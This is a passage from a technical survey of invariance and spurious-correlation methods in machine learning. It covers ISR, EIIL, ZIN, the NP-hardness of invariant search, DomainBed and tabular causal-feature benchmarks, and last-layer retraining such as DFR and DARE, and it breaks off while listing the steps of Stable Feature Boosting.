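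*Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery* (ISR) tries to avoid IRM's failure in the linear Gaussian model by looking for the directions in which the data change, instead of searching for an invariant classifier. Within one class, the average of the invariant features is the same in every environment, so any difference between the environments' averages must come from unstable features. ISR removes the directions in which the averages differ and trains an ordinary classifier on what is left. In the example with a and b, the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the difference is (2, −2). Removing that direction leaves a + b, the same misleading feature that IRM accepts. A third environment would normally show that a + b changes too, so this version of ISR also needs d_e + 1 environments.

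Another version of ISR compares the covariances of a single class across environments. If the variance of the unstable features is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, the difference between the two covariance matrices involves every unstable direction. Two environments are then enough, however many unstable features there are. This works only if the mixture is linear, the variance of every unstable feature differs between the environments, and the covariance of the invariant features does not. If a real sign of disease varies more among one hospital's patients than another's, ISR will remove that sign.

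### Guessing the environments

All these methods need to know which environment each example came from. When the data arrive already pooled, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to reconstruct useful environments. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Hold that model fixed and divide the training examples between two environments so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
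3. Train a new model on the inferred environments with IRM, group DRO or a similar method.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on a spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. With this split of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 100% of one environment and 0% of the other, instead of 80% and 90%. By the earlier calculation, the penalty on the colour rule rises from 0.0075 in each environment to about 0.07 in one and 2.2 in the other. Shape still matches the label 75% of the time in both.

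EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. The difference between EIIL and IRM is about as large as the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, EIIL with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO with the true group labels reached 84.6%. On the toxic comments in CivilComments, EIIL with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, and the true group labels gave 69.8%. But Creager and colleagues tuned the CivilComments settings on worst-group accuracy in validation data, which requires some group labels.

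Like Correct-n-Contrast, EIIL depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels on Colored MNIST. Above 20%, colour was clearly the better predictor in training, ERM learned colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM. Below 10%, ERM learned shape and did well, but EIIL failed because it inferred environments that made shape look unstable. When they hard-coded the reference model to use colour, EIIL worked at every noise level.

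Chen and colleagues identify two further conditions that inferred groups must meet when the label causes the features. Every predictive pattern in the spurious feature must vary between the groups, or the model can keep using it. Each label must also make up the same share of every group. Dividing examples by whether the background matches the label can violate the second condition. Suppose half of all pictures show water, and waterbirds appear in 90% of those and 40% of the others. Then 60% of the birds in the matching group are waterbirds, compared with 80% in the other group. IRM would then treat shape as unstable, as it did in Wang and Veitch's experiment with unequal label shares. Chen and colleagues also balance the labels by reweighting, and report better results than EIIL on images and text.

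### Why pooled data cannot settle the question

EIIL's problem is not specific to its design. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes two processes that produce identical pooled data but have different invariant features. Each process has two environments of equal size and binary variables for shape, colour and label.

| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Invariant feature |
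|---|---|---|---|
| First process | 75% in both environments | 80% and 90% | Shape |
| Second process | 80% and 70% | 85% in both environments | Colour |
| Pooled data from either process | 75% | 85% | Cannot be determined |

The two processes produce the same joint distribution in the pooled data, not just the same percentages. For example, shape and colour both match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of examples under either process. An algorithm given only inputs and labels must treat the two cases alike, so it will rely on an unstable feature in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any pooled distribution of the kind they consider, another process with different invariant features can produce the same distribution.

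They tested this with coloured digits. In the test data, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy when shape is invariant | Test accuracy when colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL therefore succeeds on the standard task by assuming that the pattern ERM learns most readily is spurious. This assumption is often reasonable for photographs, but the data cannot confirm it.

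Lin and colleagues instead use additional information about each example, such as the time or place of collection. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the data into environments as a function of this information, Z, and chooses the division that most penalizes the current model. Under some technical assumptions, ZIN can identify the invariant features if two conditions hold. First, Z must give no further information about the label once the invariant features are known. Second, for each spurious feature, some division based on Z must produce environments in which the feature's relation to the label differs. EIIL can violate the first condition because it assigns each example to an environment separately and can use the label to do so.

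The choice of Z makes a large difference in their experiments. In recognizing smiles in CelebA portraits, where gender is again the spurious cue, ERM had a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN did no better when Z was a single attribute, whether the person looked young, but reached 67.3% with seven attributes. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender itself. In classifying land cover from satellite data, ZIN's accuracy on Africa, which was not in the training data, was 66.1% when Z was location and 62.5% when Z was climate. According to Lin and colleagues, climate did worse because it helps to predict the type of land cover, which violates the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% without using location or climate, so its assumption probably suited this task.

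In *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) return to the setting without additional information. They train an ERM model on Colored MNIST and divide its representations into eight clusters. The clusters correspond almost perfectly to colour (99.99% purity) and less closely to the label (85.13%). In each cluster, they treat the examples with the less common label as contradicting the spurious correlation. These examples form one environment, and a mixture of them with an equal number of ordinary examples forms the other. IRM trained on these two environments reached 68.0% test accuracy, about the same as EIIL. Ordinary training on the balanced mixture alone reached 65.7%, so most of the gain came from balancing the data.

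Le and colleagues' method assumes that the clusters follow the spurious feature, although they say it places no requirements on the reference model. Lin and colleagues' second process would produce the same pooled data and therefore the same clusters, but colour would then be the feature to keep. Le and colleagues expect the clustering pattern to hold for more realistic data, because networks tend to learn spurious features early, but they tested it only on Colored MNIST.

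### The cost of searching

Finding an invariant set of variables can take too long even when the environments are labelled, the variables are named, every relation is linear and the data are unlimited. With 50 variables, ICP would have about 10¹⁵ subsets to test. Gu and colleagues ask whether a faster algorithm could exist. They consider two environments and the simplest version of the problem, which is to decide whether any set of variables has least-squares weights that are the same in both environments and not all zero.

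They prove that this problem is *NP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that no fast algorithm can solve all of those problems. Checking a proposed set takes only two regressions, so the difficulty is in finding one. The proof starts with a standard logic puzzle, in which one must choose true or false for each variable so that a long formula is true, and converts it into a pair of environments. Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to one invariant set, so a fast method for finding invariant sets would also solve the puzzles quickly.

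The problem remains hard even when the data contain enough information to identify the best invariant set and every wrong set gives clearly different predictions in the two environments. It is harder than choosing a few relevant variables for a regression, where a fast approximate method can predict reasonably well even if it picks some wrong variables. Gu and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee even a reasonable approximation to the invariant predictor in general, unless fast algorithms exist for all such problems.

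These are worst-case results, so many real datasets may be much easier. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on gradient descent performs well in practice, though without a guarantee. They also propose a faster method of their own, which minimizes

average squared error + γ · Σ_j w(j) · |β_j|,

where β_j is the weight on variable j and w(j) is large if including that variable can make the predictions differ between environments. Calculating w(j) exactly would again require an exhaustive search, so the method examines only small sets of variables, which is enough if the variables depend on one another in a sufficiently simple way. With γ = 0 this is ordinary regression on the pooled data, and with a large enough γ it gives the invariant predictor. Values in between keep some of the predictive power of unstable features, at the cost of some protection if their relation to the label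 changes.

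## How the methods compare with ordinary training

Theory can show where invariance methods may fail, but experiments are needed to find out how often they beat ordinary training (ERM) on realistic data. A method may fail to beat ERM because invariant or causal features are not the best predictors in the new environments, because the algorithm missed the features it was designed to find, or because the test contains no change that lowers the accuracy of a model using unstable features. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these reasons applies, so interpreting a result also requires knowing how the comparison was designed.

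### DomainBed

Researchers used to test each new method on their own choice of datasets, networks and settings, which made the reported gains hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested the methods under identical conditions, using a software package called DomainBed. The paper's first version compared nine algorithms, which grew to fourteen in the version published in 2021. The figures below come from the published version.

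DomainBed contains seven image datasets, each with several environments. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are synthetic. The PACS environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Office-Home and DomainNet also vary the picture style. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita consists of Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images. In each run, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one.

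Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every algorithm by trying 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, for each hidden environment. Except on the digits, every algorithm started from the same network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and used the same data augmentation. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 58,000 models.

Someone still has to pick one of the 20 candidates, and they compared three rules for doing so:

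- Pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
- Leave out each training environment in turn, and pick the settings that do best on average on the one left out.
- Pick the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. This rule is an "oracle", since a developer would not have those data.

The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL makes the means and covariances of the features match across environments.

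| Method | Chosen on training environments | Chosen on left-out environments | Chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point, but in their own table CORAL is 1.8 points ahead under the left-out rule. They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, though with only three repetitions a small real gain could easily go undetected. The safest conclusion seems to be that any gains were small.

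Under the first rule, IRM trails ERM by 8.5 points in total, and 7.0 of those points come from DomainNet, where IRM reached 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. On Terra Incognita, where the background is the most obvious candidate for a spurious feature, IRM reached 47.6% and ERM 46.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by an average of 3.7 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the accuracy of networks pretrained on ImageNet in new environments depends mainly on their original accuracy on ImageNet.

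These results are evidence about the algorithms more than about the aim of learning invariant features. Nobody measured whether the features that IRM learned were invariant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that most of the methods can imitate ERM, for instance when the penalty weight is zero, so a near-tie with ERM may only mean that tuning had largely disabled the method.

### Choosing a model without test data

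On Colored MNIST, the advantage of IRM and V-REx over ERM depended almost entirely on how models were picked. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz picked models by their accuracy on the training environments, ERM reached 51.5%, IRM 52.0% and V-REx 51.8%. When they picked by accuracy on the test environment, ERM reached 57.8%, IRM 67.7% and V-REx 67.0%.

The first set of figures follows from how often colour and shape match the label. Colour matches it in 90%, 80% and 10% of images in the three environments, and shape matches it in 75%. If the 10% environment is hidden, a model that uses colour does better on held-out training data than one that uses shape, so the rule selects it, and it is right on 10% of the test images. If either of the other environments is hidden, colour matches the label in only about half of the training images, so even ERM learns shape and scores about 75%. The average is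 (75 + 75 + 10)/3, or 53.3%, and all but one of the fourteen algorithms came within two points of that.

So IRM did produce better candidates, but the rule discarded them. Leaving out a training environment doesn't help either. With three environments, one of them hidden, that leaves only one to train on, and IRM needs at least two to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete unless it comes with a way to choose its settings. This is a fair criticism of IRM, because its results depend heavily on the penalty weight λ.

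*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that information from the test data may leak and influence the results even under DomainBed's standard procedure. It therefore recommends testing each trained model on several unseen environments instead of one.

The test itself is also open to doubt. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes which images occur but probably not the true relation between image and label. If so, IRM's constraint has nothing to exclude, as when annotators assign labels by looking at the image. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to recognize cartoons, when labeling a few cartoons would be easier.

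### Causal features in sixteen tables

DomainBed can't show whether a model would do better if it used only stable features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this more directly by choosing the features by hand. They used 16 tasks with tabular data, whose columns have documented meanings, such as age or education. The tasks include predicting income, unemployment, voting, diabetes and readmission to hospital.

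Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, and then sorted the features of each task by their causal relationship to the label. They called a feature *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. *Arguably causal* features include the causal ones, features that may affect the label, and features that affect the label but may also be affected by it. *Anti-causal* features are those that the label almost certainly affects and that do not plausibly affect the label.

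The diabetes task has 25 features, and its environments are groups of people who differ by race. The four causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The 17 arguably causal features also include obesity, diet and exercise. These influence the risk of diabetes, but people often change their habits after a diagnosis. The six anti-causal features include high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance, which people have more reason to buy after a diagnosis.

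For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained a wide range of models, from boosted decision trees to neural networks. They tried 50 settings per method and picked models by their accuracy on validation data from the training environments. The main results come from 42,000 trained models.

In all 16 tasks, the models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, up to the margin of error. The models trained on arguably causal features came next, and those trained on only causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

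Using only causal features rarely reduced the drop in accuracy in a new environment, a benefit that could have justified their lower accuracy. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in models that used all the features. It fell less with only the causal features in one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model always predicted the majority label. The drop with the arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the drop with all the features in 15 of the 16 tasks.

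Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also ran causal algorithms on the tasks that had enough training environments. IRM, REx and three related methods did not beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of eight tasks. ICP found causes in only one of six tasks.

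The researchers may have sorted some features wrongly. To check, they removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Their conclusion held in every task except predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. In that task, removing the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new environment. Since the skill almost certainly affects whether the answer is correct, this exception doesn't strengthen the case for causal features.

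This is the best evidence so far about the aim, because no algorithm had to find the features. It counts against the advice to keep only features known to be causes, but it is weaker evidence against using the complete set of causal parents, because nobody had that set. In the hospital mortality task, only five of 7,491 features qualified as causal. The theory also guarantees the lowest worst-case error under arbitrarily large interventions, not high accuracy in one particular new environment. Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory but suggest its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. In their simulations, causal features became the best choice only after a strong shift.

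### Stand-ins for missing causes

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain how a model restricted to causes can lose when some of the causes are missing from the data. Their example has two causes, C1 and C2, of which only C2 appears in the data, and a feature X that does not cause Y:

Y ← C1 + C2 + noise

X ← C1 − C2 + noise

Both causes and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors below follow from these equations, for rules fitted before anything changes. A rule that uses only C2 has a mean squared error of 2, because it does not account for C1 or the noise in Y. The sum X + C2 equals C1 plus noise, so a rule that also uses X can estimate C1. The best rule with both features is 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X, and its error is 1.5.

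Whether X helps depends on which part of the system changes. If a new environment adds noise with variance v to X, the error of the two-feature rule rises to 1.5 + v/4, so using X is worse than leaving it out once v exceeds 2. If the average of C1 shifts by m instead, the error is 2 + m² without X and only 1.5 + m²/4 with it. In this case, a rule based only on the observed causes is no longer invariant, and leaving out the non-causal feature makes the model less robust.

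Nastl and Hardt offer a simpler reason why using all the features worked. They argue that if environments differ only in how often each kind of example occurs, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others, and that flexible models come close to it on many tabular datasets. The best classifier does stay the same if the change in frequency depends only on the inputs, but not in general. The environments of Colored MNIST also differ only in how often each combination of shape, colour and label occurs, yet the best classifier in one environment predicts the opposite label from the same colour as the best classifier in another.

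### When training and test accuracy rise together

The main reply to these results is that the tests are flawed. When many models' accuracy in a new environment is plotted against their accuracy in the training environments, the points often lie close to a rising line. Miller and colleagues described this pattern in 2021 and called it *accuracy on the line*. The pattern is puzzling if spurious correlations are common, because exploiting them should raise a model's accuracy in the training environments and lower it in the new one.

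Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern is an artifact of the benchmarks. In many popular test sets, they say, the spurious correlations don't change in a way that would hurt a model that relies on them. Removing spurious features therefore gives a method no advantage on such a benchmark, and ERM's success there is little evidence of robustness.

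Suppose that, in the coloured digits, shape matches the label in 75% of both training and test images, while colour matches it in 85% of training images and 80% of test images. Colour is spurious by the stability definition because its relation to the label has changed, but a model that follows colour still beats one that follows shape on the test images, by 80% to 75%. Removing colour improves test accuracy only if colour matches the label in fewer than 75% of test images, so a benchmark needs a large enough change in the correlation. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, which gives a similar condition in general form, a test is informative about causal representations if the non-causal correlations reverse or become sufficiently weak, and benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between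 the two accuracies.

The results depend on the training environments as well as the test environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments that add a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour matched the label in 70% of the added images, the standard methods still did far worse in their worst environment than in a typical one. When it matched in only 20%, the gap was much smaller. With the 10% environment held out, colour matches the label in 80% of the pooled training data in the first case, so it predicts the label better than shape does. In the second case it matches in about 63%, so shape is the better predictor and ERM would not reduce its training error by preferring colour.

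Average accuracy over the whole test set can also hide worse performance on unusual images. Suppose one model is right on 80% of ordinary test images and 60% of unusual ones, while a model with higher training accuracy is right on 90% and 45%. If 30% of the images are unusual, the second model has higher overall accuracy, 76.5% against 74%, even though it does much worse on the unusual images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based search called OODSelect to look for such images in widely used benchmarks. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher training accuracy tended to have lower test accuracy. Such a search will find some images by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the subsets were large and their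 images had recognizable content in common.

This argument is limited because a rising line depends on which models are plotted. If a set of networks all followed colour on the same 20% of images and differed only in how well they read the digits in the rest, their two accuracies would rise together even if the test reversed the colours. A rising line is therefore a reason to be cautious about a benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark is useless.

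Selecting benchmarks also risks circular reasoning, because if researchers kept only those on which ERM fails, ERM would fail on all of them. A benchmark is worth keeping if its changes resemble those in deployment, which in some applications may be mild enough for ERM to be the right choice. So Salaudeen and colleagues weaken the evidence against invariance methods without supplying evidence for them. Nastl and Hardt argue that proponents of causal methods should have to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed. They name two promising medical cases, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of the clinical information system, but did not test either.

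### Benchmarks that disagree

According to Zuo and Wang, Bell and colleagues showed in *Reassessing the validity of spurious correlations benchmarks* (2024) that the methods that perform best often differ from one spurious correlations benchmark to another. A high rank on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method works well in general. Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

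Recent results show the same disagreement. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) compares several methods on Waterbirds and on MetaShift and NICO++, two other photograph collections in which the surroundings vary. The table lists worst-group accuracy. LISA blends pairs of training examples, DaC recombines parts of images, and DFR retrains only the last layer of the network. GRSSL is the paper's new method.

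| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 59.8% | 81.9% |
| DaC | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| GRSSL | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

Group DRO gains 20.8 points over ERM on Waterbirds but only 1.2 on NICO++, and in DomainBed it does worse than ERM on average. LISA ranks below Group DRO on two of the benchmarks and above it on the third. Someone who looked only at Waterbirds would see five methods within about three points of one another, all far ahead of ERM.

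GRSSL cuts the object out of each training photograph and uses an image generator to give it four new backgrounds. It then trains the network to produce similar representations for versions of the same object, and finishes with Group DRO. The comparison with ERM is unequal because GRSSL used group labels in training and in choosing settings, while ERM used none. GRSSL leads the best competing method on each benchmark, by 0.1 points on Waterbirds and NICO++, which is well within the variation between runs, and by 3.4 points on MetaShift.

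Removing the step that aligns the representations is a better test of the algorithm. This lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.5% to 89.6%, below that of Group DRO without any generated images. Enforcing invariance therefore seems to have helped where extra data alone did not. But the researchers knew in advance that the model should ignore the background, so the result is weak evidence about methods that must learn what to ignore from several environments.

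### Correction with little data

Most of these comparisons also assume enough examples of the rare groups to tune a method properly. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, dropped that assumption, using synthetic and real images with very little training and validation data and an extremely strong spurious correlation. The validation data also contained the correlation, as it probably would in a hospital that had collected only one biased dataset.

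The comparison covered five ways to correct a model that already relies on the spurious feature: Group DRO, DFR, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both find the direction in the network's representation that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC then projects that direction out, while RR-ClArC penalizes the model for being sensitive to it. CFKD alters images slightly so that the model's decision changes, and adds such images to the training data to break the correlation.

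In Delzer and Bender's study, the three methods that use explanations of the model's behaviour, CFKD and the two versions of ClArC, generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved generalization most consistently. But Bender also introduced CFKD, in 2023, so the study is not an independent test of it. Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to a model that was already biased, although researchers normally use it from the start of training. They did not test IRM or V-REx, so their ranking doesn't cover methods that compare environments.

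Their findings about practical obstacles probably apply more widely. Every method except CFKD needed group labels, which are rarely available. Delzer and Bender therefore ran those methods twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions a model relies on. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the rare groups were very small.

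Choosing settings was unreliable too, because the validation data contained so few examples from the rare groups. If a validation set has ten images from a rare group and a model's true accuracy on that group is 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 14 points, so a developer could not reliably tell a setting that reaches 70% from one that reaches 60%. Choosing by overall accuracy instead favours the model that relies on the spurious feature when the validation data contains the same correlation, as happened in DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST.

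## Whether unstable features must be removed

The methods described so far try to stop a model from using unstable features. Two lines of work question whether this is necessary. One finds that ordinary training (ERM) often learns the invariant features anyway but gives them too little weight in the final prediction. The other keeps the unstable features and tries to infer how they relate to the label in each new environment.

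### Learned but underweighted

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether a network that relies on the background can also recognize the birds. They trained networks with ERM on Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary test images and on birds against plain grey. When the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When it matched in every training image, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5% on the grey images. The biased networks had therefore learned to recognize the birds almost as well as the network trained on grey backgrounds, but their predictions often followed the background when it conflicted with the bird.

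The last layer of such a network is linear, so it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In the pooled training data for the coloured digits, the best weights are the log-odds, 1.099 for shape and 1.735 for colour, so the network follows colour whenever the two disagree. Refitting the weights on images where colour matches the label half the time would reduce colour's weight to 0 and leave shape's at 1.099, without changing the features.

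*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, does this for a whole network:

1. Train the network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Assemble a small dataset with equally many examples from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues take it from the validation data, keeping all of the smallest group and sampling the others down to its size.
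4. Fit a new last layer to the frozen features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Repeat this for ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

The table shows the worst-group accuracy they report, with earlier published figures for Group DRO.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
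| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR | Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

DFR roughly matches Group DRO on three of the four benchmarks, although it needs no group labels for the training data. The comparison is slightly uneven because DFR fits its last layer to validation data that Group DRO uses only for tuning. DFR also lowers average accuracy. On Waterbirds, it falls from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background helps classify most of the images.

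### Where Group DRO makes its gains

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found that training an entire network with Group DRO's loss is not enough to produce better features. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves the method almost nothing to improve. With standard settings on CelebA, both ERM and Group DRO classified at least 99.9% of the worst group correctly in training but only 41.1% in the test. With a penalty on large weights a thousand times stronger, neither method could fit every training example. ERM then fit the rare group poorly and classified 37.8% of it correctly in the test, while Group DRO classified 86.7% correctly.

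Even with a strong penalty, Group DRO generalizes less well to small groups. In Waterbirds, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images, and accuracy on it was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant, so that training concentrates more on small groups.

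*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tests whether Group DRO also learns better features. The paper uses DFR to give ERM and Group DRO networks new last layers. On Waterbirds, this changed worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ERM and from 90.6% to 90% for Group DRO. With new last layers, no method designed to protect rare groups beat ERM by more than one or two points across the paper's image and text datasets. Because every set of features got the same kind of last layer, this is strong evidence that Group DRO's gains on these benchmarks come mostly from better last-layer weights.

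The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence that ERM learns good features from biased data, because the networks had already trained on other data. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% on Waterbirds with a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. A larger network reached 94% without that training and 94.3% with it. Networks that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and on satellite images. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. Training on the target data mattered more on their other datasets, including CelebA.

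### Finding the weights without target labels

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran a similar test on image datasets from DomainBed. They trained a network with ERM on the training environments, froze its features, and fitted a new last layer using labelled examples from both the training and test environments. They call this "cheating", since a developer would not have the test labels. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods, and usually close to that of training the whole network with the same extra data. Cheating did not work reliably with pretrained features that had not been through ERM training, so ERM had added useful features here.

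Good weights therefore exist, but someone still has to find them without the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose *domain-adjusted regression* (DARE), which rescales the frozen features x separately in each environment e:

z = Σ_e^(−1/2) · (x − μ_e),

where μ_e is the mean of the features and Σ_e their covariance matrix. The rescaled features have mean zero and variance 1, and are uncorrelated with one another. DARE fits one linear classifier to the rescaled data from all the training environments. It also requires the average example in each environment to get the same probability for every class, so that a shift in the mean has no effect on predictions. In a new environment, whose covariance is unknown, DARE uses the average of the training adjustments.

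Suppose two hospitals record the same blood test in different units, so the numbers at one are ten times larger. The best weight for the test at that hospital is ten times smaller, so IRM would reject the feature as unstable. Dividing by each hospital's standard deviation makes one weight correct at both. DARE can keep an unstable feature by undoing the change in this way, if it estimates the scale well. Unlabelled data from a new hospital would be enough to measure the scale directly.

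DARE's gains were modest. On Office-Home, it beat an ordinary last layer on the same features by about three points in each of the four environments. On VLCS, it was no better on average and 3.6 points worse in one environment. Rescaling also can't detect a feature whose relationship to the label has reversed, because a feature and its negative have the same variance.

### What a new last layer cannot fix

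DFR needs a balanced dataset, so someone has to name the spurious attribute and find enough examples that break the correlation. Such examples may be very scarce, as in Delzer and Bender's experiments, where DFR did less well. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later method by Qiu and colleagues that avoids the need for a balanced dataset by giving more weight to held-out training examples with a high loss. This should help if those examples mostly contradict the spurious correlation, but some may be mislabeled.

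A new last layer also cannot use information that the earlier layers have failed to extract. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a network from random weights on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The task was to classify the bottom half. When the top half matched the label in every training image, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer still gave high accuracy if the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or a truck. When the top half matched in 99% of the training images, a new last layer worked well for all three kinds of picture.

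*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer network mathematically and describes a case where ERM quickly learns the spurious feature and hardly learns the intended one. The argument that ERM-trained networks already contain the intended features is therefore an empirical claim about particular networks and datasets. It is most convincing for large pretrained networks, and least convincing when the spurious correlation is nearly perfect and the intended feature is hard to learn.

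### A cue that reverses

DFR leaves the background in the representation, but it still aims for a classifier that ignores it, and this can waste information. Suppose a cue matches a yes-or-no label in 90% of cases at one hospital and 10% at another, and that both labels are equally common. At the second hospital, predicting the opposite of the cue is right 90% of the time. The cue provides the same amount of information about the label at both hospitals:

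1 + 0.9 · log₂(0.9) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits.

If someone pools equal amounts of data from each hospital and discards the hospitals' names, the cue matches the label half the time and gives no information about the label.

A stable cue can reveal the direction of the unstable one without any labels. Let the stable cue be right 75% of the time at both hospitals, and suppose the two cues make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. At the first hospital this happens in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of cases, and at the second in 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%. Anyone can count agreements in unlabelled data. If a is the rate of agreement and r is the accuracy of the unstable cue, then

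a = 0.75r + 0.25(1 − r), so r = (a − 0.25)/0.5.

An agreement rate of 30% gives r = 10%, so the cue should be reversed.

### Stable Feature Boosting

Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, turn this idea into a general method, *Stable Feature Boosting* (SFB). During training, SFB splits a network's features into a stable part and an unstable part. It applies a penalty such as IRM's to the stable part, and trains a separate classifier on the unstable part for each environment. Another penalty discourages the two parts from depending on each other among examples with the same label. In a new environment with unlabelled data, SFB then takes four steps:

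1. Use the stable predictor to give each example a provisional label, or *pseudo-label*, Ŷ.
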